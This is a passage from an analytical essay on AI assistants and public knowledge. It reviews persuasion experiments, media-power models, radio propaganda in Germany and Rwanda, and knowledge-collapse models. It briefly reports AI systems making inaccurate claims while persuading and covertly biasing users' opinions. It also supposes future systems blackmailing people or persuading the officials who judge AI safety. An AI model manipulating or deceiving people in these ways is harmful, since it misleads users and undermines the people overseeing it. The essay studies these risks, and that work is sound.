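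Comparing different kinds of Wikipedia articles gives better evidence of AI's own effect. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu et al., 2025) found that after ChatGPT came out, views and edits fell more for articles that closely resembled what ChatGPT could write than for those that did not. Both kinds faced the same competition from video, so AI probably explains at least some of the difference.

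An 8% fall would not in itself threaten one of the most visited sites in the world, but it could leave Wikipedia with fewer editors and donors. Donors are readers, and volunteer editors usually start as readers who notice a mistake and correct it. People who get Wikipedia's information from an AI assistant don't see the "edit" button, so they are less likely to start editing.

#### Stack Overflow

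The steepest decline is at Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. It received roughly 200,000 new questions a month at its peak in 2014 and fewer than 4,000 in December 2025. Only part of this decline can be due to ChatGPT, because the monthly number had already fallen by about half when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Many common questions already had answers by then, and users had complained for years that moderators were unfriendly to beginners.

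Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs tried to isolate AI's effect on Stack Overflow in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024). They compared the site with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, since ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow was 25% lower than the comparison suggested it would have been without ChatGPT. Both beginners and experienced programmers posted less, so the site lost more than easy or repeated questions.

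Six months is a short period, and nobody can apply the same method to 2026, because AI assistants that are excellent at mathematics are now available almost everywhere, which leaves no comparison group. AI probably caused much of the rest of the fall since 2022, but the size of its effect can't be measured without such a group.

Programmers may be no worse off using an AI assistant instead of Stack Overflow, since it answers in seconds what used to take hours. But conversations with an assistant are private, so other programmers can't read, criticise and improve the answers as they could on Stack Overflow's public pages. If the assistant gives a thousand programmers the same faulty code, the next one to ask will have no public page to check for a warning.

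#### Which alternatives are safe

Taxpayers fund health ministries, weather services and national statistics offices, and university researchers do not rely on advertising, so these sources do not lose funding when people stop visiting their websites. In 2026, a parent who doubted an assistant's advice about fever could still find an official page that did not depend on AI. The loss of visitors has so far hurt commercial publishers and volunteers, whose work includes finding errors in official information.

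## How far a dominant source can change beliefs and conduct

Good alternatives to a dominant source protect a country only if people pay attention to them. In *Media Power*, the economist Andrea Prat (2018) studies how much a news source could influence an election through its share of people's attention. He defines a source's power as its ability to make voters choose a candidate they would reject if all reporting were unbiased. Nobody can observe this power directly, so Prat calculates an upper limit by assuming the conditions most favorable to the source's owner.

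A source's share of attention is smaller than its share of the audience. Someone who follows four news sources gives each a quarter of their attention. A source's overall share is the average across all voters, counting zero for those who don't follow it. If 60% of voters get news from an AI assistant and each of them also follows two other sources, the assistant has 20% of voters' attention.

### The most a source could do to an election

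Prat's 2015 draft of the article contains the simplest version of the calculation. There are two candidates, A and B, and B is better. A fraction q of honest news favours B, where q is more than half. Each voter remembers one piece of news and votes for the candidate it favours, so B wins with a share q of the vote.

Now the owner of a source with a share a of people's attention starts to publish only news that favours A. B's votes can then come only from people who remember something from another source, so B's share falls to (1 − a)q. A wins if this is below half, which happens whenever q is less than 1 / (2(1 − a)). In a fair election B would have led by q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1. Putting the largest q that still lets A win into this expression gives the largest lead that the owner can overturn:

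power = a / (1 − a), up to a maximum of 1

A source with 10% of attention could reverse an election lead of up to 11 percentage points, or about 56% to 44%. With 30% it could reverse a 43-point lead, and with 50% it could reverse any lead. Prat estimated that News Corp, which owned Fox News, could reverse a lead of up to 22 points in 2012, more than the winning margin in most American presidential elections. According to Columbia Business School's *Who Controls Votes*, Prat and Kennedy found at least one organisation with 8% of attention or more in each of 36 countries. That share would be enough to reverse a lead of almost 9 points.

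A source's power grows faster than its share of attention. If three AI assistants with 15% of attention each had unrelated biases, each could overturn a lead of about 18 points. If they shared the same bias, they would act like one source with 45% and could overturn a lead of 82 points. This is another reason why errors shared by rival models matter so much.

The formula is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes that:

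- the owner cares only about getting A elected, not about profit or reputation
- voters never suspect the bias and never leave the source
- each voter divides attention equally among their sources and remembers one item
- the other sources stay honest.

Relaxing the first two assumptions would lower the limit, while relaxing the third can raise it. Prat also calculated a worst case in which each group of voters remembers either one item or a great many, whichever suits the owner better. This roughly doubled the American figures.

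To get a more realistic estimate, Prat calculated what share of voters would have to be naive, meaning that they never suspect bias, to explain the effects researchers had measured. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan had compared American towns that got Fox News on cable between 1996 and 2000 with towns that did not. They found that the channel raised the Republican vote share by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. Since Fox News had about 16% of attention in 2012, the upper figure would require only 8.5% of voters to be naive. But Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu's study of the same channel implied that about 82% of voters were naive.

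| Share of attention | Largest lead overturned if all voters are naive | If 82% are naive | If 8.5% are naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 points | 9 points | 0.9 points |
| 30% | 43 points | 33 points | 2.6 points |
| 50% | Any lead | 69 points | 4.4 points |

(The last two columns multiply a by the naive share before applying the formula.)

Estimates of one television channel's effect differ by a factor of more than ten, and studies of partisan newspapers found no effect. An AI assistant produces text, as a newspaper does, but it can also hold a conversation. Its influence would depend on how readily people believe it as well as how much attention they give it.

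### How far a conversation moves people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) reports the largest experiment on this question. British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The researchers had told each model which side to argue. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

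Two other experiments used similar methods. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had models argue for a leading candidate in the American, Canadian and Polish elections. Thomas Costello and colleagues asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, and GPT-4 then argued against it. The figures for Costello's experiment come from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues.

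| Experiment | Participants | Average effect, on a scale of 100 | What was left later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, political issues | 76,977 | 9.4 points | 36% to 42% after a month, for GPT-4o |
| Lin and colleagues, American election | More than 2,000 | 3.9 points towards Harris, among likely Trump voters | About a third after a month |
| Costello and colleagues, conspiracy theories | 2,190 | 16.5 points less belief | Effect still present after two months |

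A 9-point effect on this scale could mean that most people moved a little or that a few moved a lot, so it does not mean that 9% of people changed sides.

The American result is the smallest, although it took only about six minutes of conversation (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). The chatbot arguing for Trump did worse still, moving likely Harris voters by about 1.5 points. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters moved by around 10 points. Americans had been hearing about Donald Trump for nine years, so a chatbot could tell them little that was new. People who have no opinion to defend, like the parent asking about fever, should be easier to move.

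Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment with 1,242 people in which talking to a language model changed beliefs about trivia answers by 17 percentage points, compared with 9 after talking to another person.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared several AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. The models still shifted people's views 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader.

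The model's advantage over debaters came from writing faster and at greater length. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the model produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers made the model write as slowly and briefly as a debater, its advantage over debaters who had practised against it disappeared.

### Persuasion and accuracy

The 2025 experiments also suggest that information is what makes models persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues told models to use one of eight strategies, such as storytelling or appealing to a person's moral values. Telling them to give lots of facts and evidence worked best, and was 27% more persuasive than just telling them to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring arguments to each person added less than one point with every method the researchers tried. But they gave the models only a person's opinion and a few personal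 details, and an assistant that someone has used for a year may have much more information about them.

Most of the models' claims were accurate, but the settings that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate too. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, the share of its claims rated accurate in fact-checking fell from 78% to 62%. Models made about six checkable claims in the average conversation, and 16% of these were inaccurate. Under the most persuasive combination of settings, a model made about 22 per conversation, and nearly 30% were inaccurate.

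The evidence suggests that the false claims did not make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it was no more persuasive than when it tried to use real facts. Conversations with more false claims were not more persuasive either, once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. A model that has to produce 22 facts in nine minutes probably runs out of accurate ones and starts making false claims.

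Lin and colleagues also found no sign that false claims helped persuade people. But the models arguing for right-wing candidates made more of them, even when told to be truthful. Vargiu and Nai treat this as a cause for concern in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), a commentary on both studies. A company that trained its assistant to be more convincing, perhaps just to please customers, could unintentionally make it less accurate.

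These findings are only partly comforting. If false claims don't make a source more persuasive, a dishonest owner gains nothing by using them, but could persuade people just as well with true claims that all favour one side.

Costello and colleagues later tested whether AI can promote conspiracy theories as effectively as it can refute them. In experiments with 2,724 Americans who were unsure about a theory, GPT-4o raised belief when told to argue for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when told to argue against it. OpenAI's safeguards did little to stop the model from promoting the theories. However, telling it to use only accurate information made it much less persuasive in promoting them, and a second, corrective conversation reversed the increase in belief. Truth may therefore have an advantage, but only if whoever controls the model wants it to be accurate and people return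 for a correction.

### When people ask and nobody argues

In all these experiments, somebody had told the AI to win an argument. People who use an ordinary assistant usually just want an answer, and the evidence on that kind of use is more favourable. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute randomly assigned 2,858 people to research political questions using either a chatbot or a web search. Both groups ended up believing more true statements and fewer false ones, by about the same amount. This shows that replacing search with an accurate chatbot does little harm to what people know, but not what would happen if the chatbot were inaccurate.

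Some studies test how AI systems influence people who rely on them for help with a task, without the systems having to argue with anyone. This is much closer to how people use an assistant every day. Bengio and colleagues report one study in which 108 people used an AI system to help them make a decision based on 40,000 words of documents, with $30 available as an incentive. When the system was secretly set up to cause mistakes, the error rate rose by 40 percentage points. In another study, 1,506 people wrote about a social issue with an AI system that suggested biased wording. Their own opinions moved 13 points towards the bias, and fewer than 30% of them noticed it.

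Relying on AI to judge news may also weaken people's ability to judge it themselves. Anku Rani and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab followed 67 people for a month as they sorted real news items from fake ones. Their accuracy rose by about 21% when an AI system helped them. By the fourth week, their unaided accuracy on new items had fallen by about 15%. The study was very small, and some people may have lost interest. But if the result holds up, people would get worse at spotting an assistant's errors as they came to depend on it.

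Assistants also give political advice when asked. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports that chatbots recommended candidates to Americans before the November 2026 midterms. Nobody has measured how many people followed the advice.

### What the laboratory leaves out

Laboratory effects can greatly overstate what AI would do to a whole country, for four reasons.

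#### Attention

Participants in these experiments are paid, which Hackenburg and colleagues consider perhaps the most important limit on their results. They note that long conversations full of facts persuade best, but few people would choose to have one about housing policy. Participants in Lin's experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). This could have put them on their guard, or made them report the change of mind they thought the researchers wanted.

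A campaign that wants voters to talk to its chatbot must first pay to find them. Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and colleagues estimated in 2025 that persuading one voter with a chatbot would cost $48 to $74, compared with about $100 by ordinary campaign methods. The saving is too small to transform politics, and the researchers thought the ordinary methods were much easier to expand.

#### Rival messages

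A study participant hears one side without interruption, unlike a voter, who hears from both. In *Weaponising AI* (2026), Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, argues that everyone involved in elections will soon have persuasive AI. Access would then be roughly equal, and what mattered would be how each side used it.

#### Fading

More than half of the political effect had faded after a month, but repetition can make up for this. If someone had the same conversation every month, each one moved their opinion by 12 points, and 40% of any shift lasted until the next, their opinion would eventually be 20 points from where it began just after each conversation and 8 points from it just before the next. These figures are too high, because the tenth conversation would surely change their opinion less than the first.

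#### From belief to action

People often change their minds without changing what they do. The best evidence that AI can affect conduct comes from the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which models were more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children. But donating at the end of a conversation takes a few seconds and requires less commitment than voting three weeks later or keeping a healthy-looking child home from school for a fortnight.

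There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. In 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. According to their draft, the comments changed minds three to six times as often as those by human users. The researchers dropped plans to publish after the forum's moderators objected that nobody had consented. People who post there want to hear counterarguments, so they are probably easier to persuade than most. Bengio and colleagues also cite an estimate that complaints written with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to win compensation. But they find little systematic evidence that people widely use AI to manipulate others, or that doing so works better than using human writing.

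#### What changes when the source is dominant

The first three limits depend on the persuader being one source among many. If a campaign chatbot moves its users by 12 points, but only 5% of voters use it, 40% of the effect lasts until the election, and a rival's chatbot cancels half of what remains, the average voter moves by 12 × 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.12 points. An assistant that 60% of people already use every week has an audience, doesn't present the rival campaign's case, and can repeat its message before the effect fades. With the same power to persuade, it would move the average voter by 12 × 0.6 = 7.2 points, or sixty times as much.

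That comparison is unfair in one way, because an assistant that argued for a candidate in every conversation would soon lose its users. A slant slight enough to escape notice might have only a tenth of the effect. The average voter would then move by about 0.7 points, which is still six times as far as the campaign chatbot would move them. These numbers are invented, but in this example the assistant's biggest advantage is its larger audience.

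### German radio before and after 1933

Radio in the twentieth century came close to being an experiment on a whole country. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2013) draws on a reversal in German radio's political slant. Until 1929, broadcasts were mostly educational and cultural. The democratic government then added political news that favoured itself, and kept the Nazis and Communists off the air. The Nazis took over the radio when Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, five weeks before the next election.

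Adena and colleagues used the power and position of transmitters to work out which places could receive a signal. They then compared how votes changed in places with and without good reception. As a check, they confirmed that reception made no difference before radio carried political news.

"Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany" estimates that the Nazis would have won 22.3% of the vote in September 1930 without radio, instead of 18.2%. By March 1933 the Nazis controlled broadcasting, and the same equipment, reaching the same homes, helped them. They won 43.9% of the vote and would have won an estimated 41.0% without radio, so radio accounted for about a quarter of their gain since November 1932.

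Three or four points can decide who governs, but control of radio had limits. The democratic government kept the Nazis off the air for more than three years, yet their vote rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 37.3% in July 1932 as the economy collapsed. Hitler gained control of radio only by becoming chancellor, so it did not put him in office. During the March campaign, radio helped the Nazis while they were already using force, attacking their opponents' meetings, shutting down newspapers and arresting Communist leaders.

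Listeners' existing beliefs made an even bigger difference. Adena and colleagues measured support for persecution after 1933 by counting antisemitic letters to a Nazi newspaper and the Jews whom the authorities deported from each place before 1942, mostly after denunciations by ordinary Germans. Radio propaganda increased both letters and deportations in places with a long history of antisemitism, such as those where mobs had attacked Jews during the Black Death. It reduced both in places with a Jewish community but no such history, perhaps because listeners there concluded that the regime was worse than they had thought.

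If an AI assistant began to promote hatred, many users would probably react as this second group of listeners did, and as many people did when Grok praised Hitler. Few would react that way to a wrong answer about incubation periods or bank deposits.

### Radio and the Rwandan genocide

Between April and July 1994, soldiers, militias and civilians in Rwanda killed at least 500,000 people, most of them members of the Tutsi minority. A popular radio station, RTLM, urged its listeners to take part. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) estimated the effect of these broadcasts on the violence. Rwanda is very hilly, so a village's reception depended partly on the hills between it and the transmitters. The study compared each village's reception with the number of people whom courts later prosecuted for violence there.

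It attributes the participation of about 51,000 perpetrators, roughly one in ten, to the broadcasts. RTLM accounts for some 22,000 of the 77,000 people prosecuted as members or accomplices of organised militias, more than a quarter, but for only about 7% of other perpetrators. Most of the effect on militias, about 16,000 people, occurred because neighbouring villages had reception. Interviews with perpetrators suggest this happened because the station persuaded a few local leaders, who then went from village to village recruiting others. A source can therefore affect the conduct of many people who never hear it.

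RTLM was in an unusually strong position because radio was most people's only source of news, listeners trusted it more than the other national station, and the government backed it. Listeners learned from its broadcasts that the state wanted the killing and would not punish them for it or for taking their victims' property. For some, knowing they could act without punishment may have mattered more than any change in their opinion of their neighbours. The same words from a station with no connection to the government would have had much less influence.

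Some researchers doubt that RTLM had this much effect. Gordon Danning, in FIRE's *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, questions whether it contributed meaningfully at all. The objection is that people who can receive a station may not listen to it, so researchers need to know a population's habits well before using reception as a measure of listening. Many rural Rwandans had no radio. But people often listened in groups, and if few people in a village listened, any effect found in the data would mean a larger effect on each listener. It would be a more serious problem if places with good reception also had something else that made violence more likely, such as easier access for militias.

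In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, the political scientist Scott Straus, who interviewed perpetrators, challenges the common view that radio sparked the genocide. He accepts that radio set off some attacks and helped leaders coordinate, but argues that such messages matter only in a wider setting of violence. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* observes that Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate can't disprove this. The estimate compares villages that were all affected by the war and the government's campaign of killing, so it shows what radio added under those conditions but not what it would have done without them.

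If the estimate is right, nine-tenths of the perpetrators would have taken part without RTLM. The station would still have been important, because the other tenth is 51,000 people. But the estimate suggests that a source of information adds to the efforts of a state and its armed supporters and seldom replaces them. The German evidence suggests the same. An AI assistant would be most dangerous if controlled by a government that could also reward people for acting on the assistant's answers and punish those who disagreed.

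### Whether far more persuasive AI would remove these limits

All of this evidence concerns human broadcasters and the AI models of the past few years. Some people argue that the evidence will soon be irrelevant because much more persuasive systems will overcome people's doubts, prior beliefs and lack of interest. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a paper in *Philosophy & Technology*, starts from the claim that AI will become far more persuasive than any human within our lifetimes, and adds that such systems may not be reliably truthful.

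Models beat champion debaters in 2026, which is some evidence that AI can be more persuasive than people. That doesn't mean it could persuade anyone of anything. Whether persuasion has a limit depends on the listener as well as the speaker, and Hackenburg and colleagues mention theories of communication that posit hard psychological limits on how far anyone can be moved.

The measured trend is also slow. In the 2025 experiments, using ten times as much computing power to train a model made it about 1.6 points more persuasive. At that rate, going from 12 points to 50 would take 24 tenfold increases, which isn't feasible. Later training can do more. Two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points. A model small enough to run on a laptop became as persuasive as a leading one when the researchers had it choose the most promising of several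 replies. A new training method could therefore raise persuasiveness by more than the trend predicts. The debaters' experiment gives a reason to doubt that the increase would be huge, because it traced the models' advantage to how much information they could deliver. People can read only so fast, so a model that already writes 300 words in a second gains little by writing faster.

Future systems might find other ways to persuade. Bengio and colleagues mention emotional attachment to AI companions, and agents that can buy people gifts or blackmail them. Laboratory experiments, with nine-minute conversations between strangers, would not detect an influence that took a year of friendship to build. Influence of this kind seems a better reason for concern than the trend in debating skill, though nobody yet knows how strong it could be across a population.

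A system might also do great damage by persuading a few people in key roles rather than the public. Only a small number of people check whether an AI system is safe to release or decide whether a country goes to war, and convincing ten of them could matter more than shifting millions of voters by a few points. They have to pay attention to the evidence, so inattention is largely removed as an obstacle to persuading them, although they have more expertise than most voters and stronger reasons to check claims.

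The *Philosophy & Technology* paper describes a different harm, which arises even if people resist. Normally a convincing argument is some evidence that its conclusion is true, because true claims are easier to argue for. Suppose that a good persuader can make a convincing case for 90% of true claims but only 30% of false ones, and that a claim has an even chance of being true. Someone who hears a convincing case for it should be 75% sure. If AI could make an equally convincing case for 90% of false claims, hearing one should leave them at 50%, where they started. A sensible person would stop being persuaded by arguments from any source that might have used AI. This would protect them from manipulation, but a health ministry would find it much harder to convince them that people without a fever were infectious, even if it had good evidence.

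## Whether the damage could be permanent

An existential catastrophe has to be permanent, so damage that lasts for decades doesn't qualify, however terrible it is. If a society trapped in false beliefs has a 2% chance of escaping each year, the chance that it is still trapped after a century is only about 13%. If the yearly chance is 0.1%, the society will probably stay trapped for the century, but it will almost certainly escape within 10,000 years, which is short compared with how long humanity might last. The damage is permanent only if the chance of escape falls almost to zero and stays there, or if another catastrophe strikes first.

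The chance of escape might fall that far if people no longer knew enough to see the problem, if their beliefs kept confirming themselves, or if someone could stop every attempt at correction.

### How accurate advice could destroy knowledge

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, describe a mathematical model in which AI gives honest, accurate advice and society's knowledge collapses anyway. (The model of an AI that averages people's beliefs, described earlier, is by Acemoglu and a different team.) The argument has five steps:

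1. A good decision needs both general and context-specific knowledge. General knowledge is the same for everyone, such as how a new disease spreads. Context-specific knowledge concerns one case, such as whether a coughing child lives with a frail grandfather. In the model, knowing all about your own child is worth nothing if nobody knows how the disease spreads.
2. Effort produces both. A doctor who works out what is wrong with one patient also learns something about the disease, and other people eventually benefit. But the doctor does it for the patient, and the general knowledge is a by-product.
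3. General knowledge goes out of date as the world changes, so people have to keep renewing it.
4. AI gives people advice about their own cases. The better the advice, the less they gain from their own effort, so they make less of it.
5. The next group of people inherits less general knowledge. This makes effort even less worthwhile, because details about a case are less useful to people who understand less about the subject.

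Acemoglu and colleagues measure general knowledge by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of society's best estimate. It changes like this:

general knowledge next period = 1 / (D + 1 / (general knowledge now + what everyone's effort adds))

D is how much the world changes between periods. If effort adds nothing, knowledge shrinks towards zero.

Whether society can get stuck without general knowledge depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it falls. If a 1% fall in the reward makes people cut their effort by less than 4%, any starting amount of knowledge, however small, grows back to a single healthy level. If they cut their effort by more than 4%, there are two stable outcomes, one with plenty of general knowledge and one with none, and a tipping point between them. As the AI's advice becomes more accurate, the tipping point rises and the healthy level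 falls until they meet. Beyond that accuracy, the only stable outcome is the one with no general knowledge.

The table shows this for one invented example, in which people cut their effort by 5% for each 1% fall in the reward for it, and a million people pool what they learn. The figures in the table come from the paper's equations.

| Chance of getting your own case right | Long-run chance of getting the general facts right | Chance of getting both right |
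|---|---|---|
| 68% (no AI) | 95% | 65% |
| 80% | 94% | 75% |
| 85% | 90% | 76% |
| 88% | 74% | 65% |
| 90% | 0% | 0% |

At first, AI helps a lot. But improving the advice from 85% to 88% leaves people worse off, because the loss of general knowledge outweighs the gain from better personal advice. The threshold for collapse is about 89%. This harm occurs even though each person is right to accept good advice and save the effort.

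Better pooling of what people learn has the opposite effect. If ten million people shared their discoveries instead of one million, the threshold would rise from 89% to about 93%. Advice that was 90% accurate would then give people an 81% chance of getting both parts right instead of causing a collapse. Each doctor's effort would inform ten times as many people, which would keep general knowledge high and make further effort worthwhile. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that better pooling always helps in their model, though with strongly diminishing returns. The benefit of pooling is one reason to worry about the decline of Stack Overflow.

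In *Discussion of "AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse"*, the economist Fetzer argues that markets make the problem worse, because they pay well for predictions about individuals and poorly for checking claims and adding to common knowledge. Fetzer wants public institutions that reward verification.

Acemoglu and colleagues also consider deliberately making AI advice less accurate. A regulator would first switch off the advice until general knowledge had recovered, then allow it again, up to the most useful level of accuracy. When the pool of contributors is very large and collapse is possible, that level is more than 80% of the way to the threshold for collapse, according to their formulas.

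### Would a collapse in the model last?

As the regulator's plan shows, a "collapse" in the model is usually reversible. With the numbers in the table, if everyone stopped making an effort, people would still have a 45% chance of getting the general facts right after ten periods and a 16% chance after a hundred. If the AI were then switched off, effort would resume and general knowledge would return to its old level in about three periods.

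The model probably makes this recovery too easy. People in it can start learning again at full speed, even without teachers, laboratories or anyone who remembers how to run a clinical trial. But nobody has a personal reason to give up good advice so that later generations will know more. The collapse lasts until society agrees to change course, which could take a very long time even though recovery remains possible. Acemoglu and colleagues don't specify how long a period is, so we can't tell from the model whether a collapse would take decades or millennia.

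### Whether people would stop learning

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no older generation. Everyone in it is alike, lives for one period and learns only to solve their own problems. Real societies have always had older people who worked to pass on what they knew. Robbins compares them to the grandmothers of evolutionary anthropology, who can no longer have children but help keep their grandchildren alive. An AI that gives good personal advice doesn't remove their reason to teach. If even a few such people keep adding to general knowledge, zero knowledge is no longer a stable outcome.

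This objection greatly weakens the argument for collapse. Suppose that, in the case above where 90% accurate advice leads to collapse, a small group of teachers contributes just 0.15% of what everyone's effort contributed before AI. The chance of getting the general facts right then settles at 81% instead of zero, and the chance of getting both right is 73%, which is better than without AI. The exact figures depend on my invented inputs, but the first few contributions matter most whenever knowledge is scarce.

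Older experts can keep a skill from being lost permanently by teaching it, but they first had to learn it through practice. A surgeon who teaches at 65 learned by operating at 30. If AI takes over the work on which beginners learn, this protection lasts only one working lifetime unless people deliberately train replacements.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, stress that collapse depends on how sharply people cut their effort, which nobody has measured. They expect this to vary a lot. Doctors and engineers have licences and reputations to protect and can be sued, so they won't stop learning just because a machine answers well, but someone filling in a tax form might. If this is right, some subjects could lose their experts while others kept them, and an average for the whole economy would be of little use.

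They also doubt how much the decline of Stack Overflow proves. Programmers may have moved their reasoning to private chats and company wikis, where researchers can't see it. And people who save an hour by using AI might spend it on harder problems that add more to public knowledge. If that happened systematically, they say, the central mechanism would fail.

Kallel and El Louadi also propose testing whether AI advice gets worse in subjects where knowledge has collapsed. They expect it to, because AI learns from people. A decline would be good evidence of a collapse, but the lack of one wouldn't refute the original model, in which the AI's personal advice stays just as accurate but becomes useless because nobody has the general knowledge needed to use it.

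They object to making AI less accurate as a policy because no company has any incentive to degrade its own product, and countries would struggle to enforce a limit on one another. They prefer better pooling. I do too, because it helps whether or not people cut their effort sharply.

### AI that makes its own discoveries

In the basic model, AI never adds to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi call this the model's most vulnerable assumption and point to AlphaFold, an AI system that predicted protein structures and gave biologists everywhere new knowledge. In mathematics the assumption is now plainly false, because AI systems prove important theorems and a computer can check the proofs.

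Acemoglu and colleagues anticipated this in an extension of their model where AI adds a fixed amount of "synthetic data" to general knowledge in each period. This makes total collapse impossible. Society can still end up at a low level of knowledge, and more accurate personal advice still lowers that level, but more synthetic data raises it. The mathematics is the same as for Robbins's grandmothers, so a small contribution can do a lot of good.

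They think synthetic data works best where something can check the answer, as in games and formal proofs. But finding out whether people without a fever spread a new disease requires testing actual patients. An AI that could order those tests, read the results and publish them would make the assumption false in medicine too.

But discoveries by AI would not solve the problem that dependence creates. If AI did most of the research and few people could follow it, humanity would have more knowledge than ever but be less able to notice when AI was wrong, or to carry on without it. An outage or a hostile owner could then take away far more than a convenient way to look things up. The discoveries protect against permanent loss only if people, or independent systems, can still check and use them.

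### Beliefs that confirm themselves

A society could also get stuck in a false belief while keeping all its experts. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a loop in which AI learns what people believe, repeats it to them, and then learns from their strengthened beliefs.

In the mathematical model, everyone estimates an unknown number and gets new evidence each round. Each person combines this evidence with the AI's answer, which combines everyone's beliefs. People treat the AI as an independent source, though part of its answer came from them, so they count the same evidence twice. This makes them overconfident, and the AI's later answers spread that overconfidence to everyone.

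The outcome depends on one number:

(number of people) × (how much the AI trusts each person) × (how much each person trusts the AI)

If it is at most 1, everyone eventually finds the truth, but if it is above 1, the group will certainly settle on a false answer. With 100 people, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough to push it above 1. A trust of 1 would mean trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. At 0.11, recycled confidence grows by about 10% a round, or nearly 14,000-fold in 100 rounds. Fresh evidence grows only a hundredfold in that time, so it can't catch up.

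Trust has to stay high for this to last. If people learned that the AI was repeating their own views and trusted it less, so that the number fell below 1, the old confidence would fade and new evidence would outweigh it. Qiu and colleagues also note that people may trust each voice less as a group grows, so the result doesn't automatically apply to a billion users. Real AI systems can also get information from sources other than their users' opinions.

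They then simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, playing members of the public. Another copy played an authority that summarised the group's views and sent the summary back. On all four topics, taken from real arguments on Reddit, the group's opinions converged near one extreme. The simulated people received no new evidence, so we can learn little from the simulation about whether facts would have corrected their views.

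To study real behaviour, Qiu and colleagues examined 837,989 conversations from about 167,000 users of a free ChatGPT site over a year, looking for a loss of variety in what people wrote about morality, politics and religion. Variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards when the site switched to newer versions of the models, which would fit the hypothesis if those versions had learned from users. But when the researchers followed the most active users individually, only two of their six measures showed a statistically significant fall. They say they aren't certain why the drops happened. A narrower range of topics in chats also doesn't show that people's beliefs have become impossible to change.

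*Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a purely conceptual paper, reaches a similar conclusion about thresholds. In its equations, education and careful selection of data can stabilize a society that would otherwise decline.

#### Several models instead of one

Having several different AI models slows one part of this decline. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested what happens when language models learn from text that language models wrote. They divided the same amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small models. In each of ten rounds, the models wrote new text, the researchers mixed it, and the models trained on the mixture. The researchers measured how well the models could still predict real Wikipedia text.

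A single model did best at first, since it had all the data. But it soon got much worse, and four models did best over all ten rounds. With models nearly three times larger, sixteen did best. Replacing a tenth of the artificial text with real text in each round helped the single model most, but hardly changed how many models worked best.

The experiment suggests that the benefit of variety can take time to appear, so a company or government comparing options this year would choose the single model, even if variety would work better later. It doesn't show that ChatGPT is getting worse. The models tested had 125 to 350 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of today's assistants, and developers of those assistants also filter their data and keep adding human writing.

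### Whether lost skills come back

The best-known evidence that AI erodes expert skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths that could become cancer. A 2025 study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres began using AI routinely. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of these examinations before the change and 22.4% after it, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026).

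Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise and speculated that doctors had come to rely too much on AI. But the study compared only two periods, and the patients or workload may have changed between them. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

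Two other studies found no such loss. In one, Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years, using more than 4,700 matched examinations. Doctors who were already good at finding growths got better even when working without AI, and the others neither improved nor declined. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) calls this reassuring, but notes that some of the researchers had developed the AI system.

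*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) is more useful here because it reports a Norwegian trial in which the researchers later took the AI away. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases.

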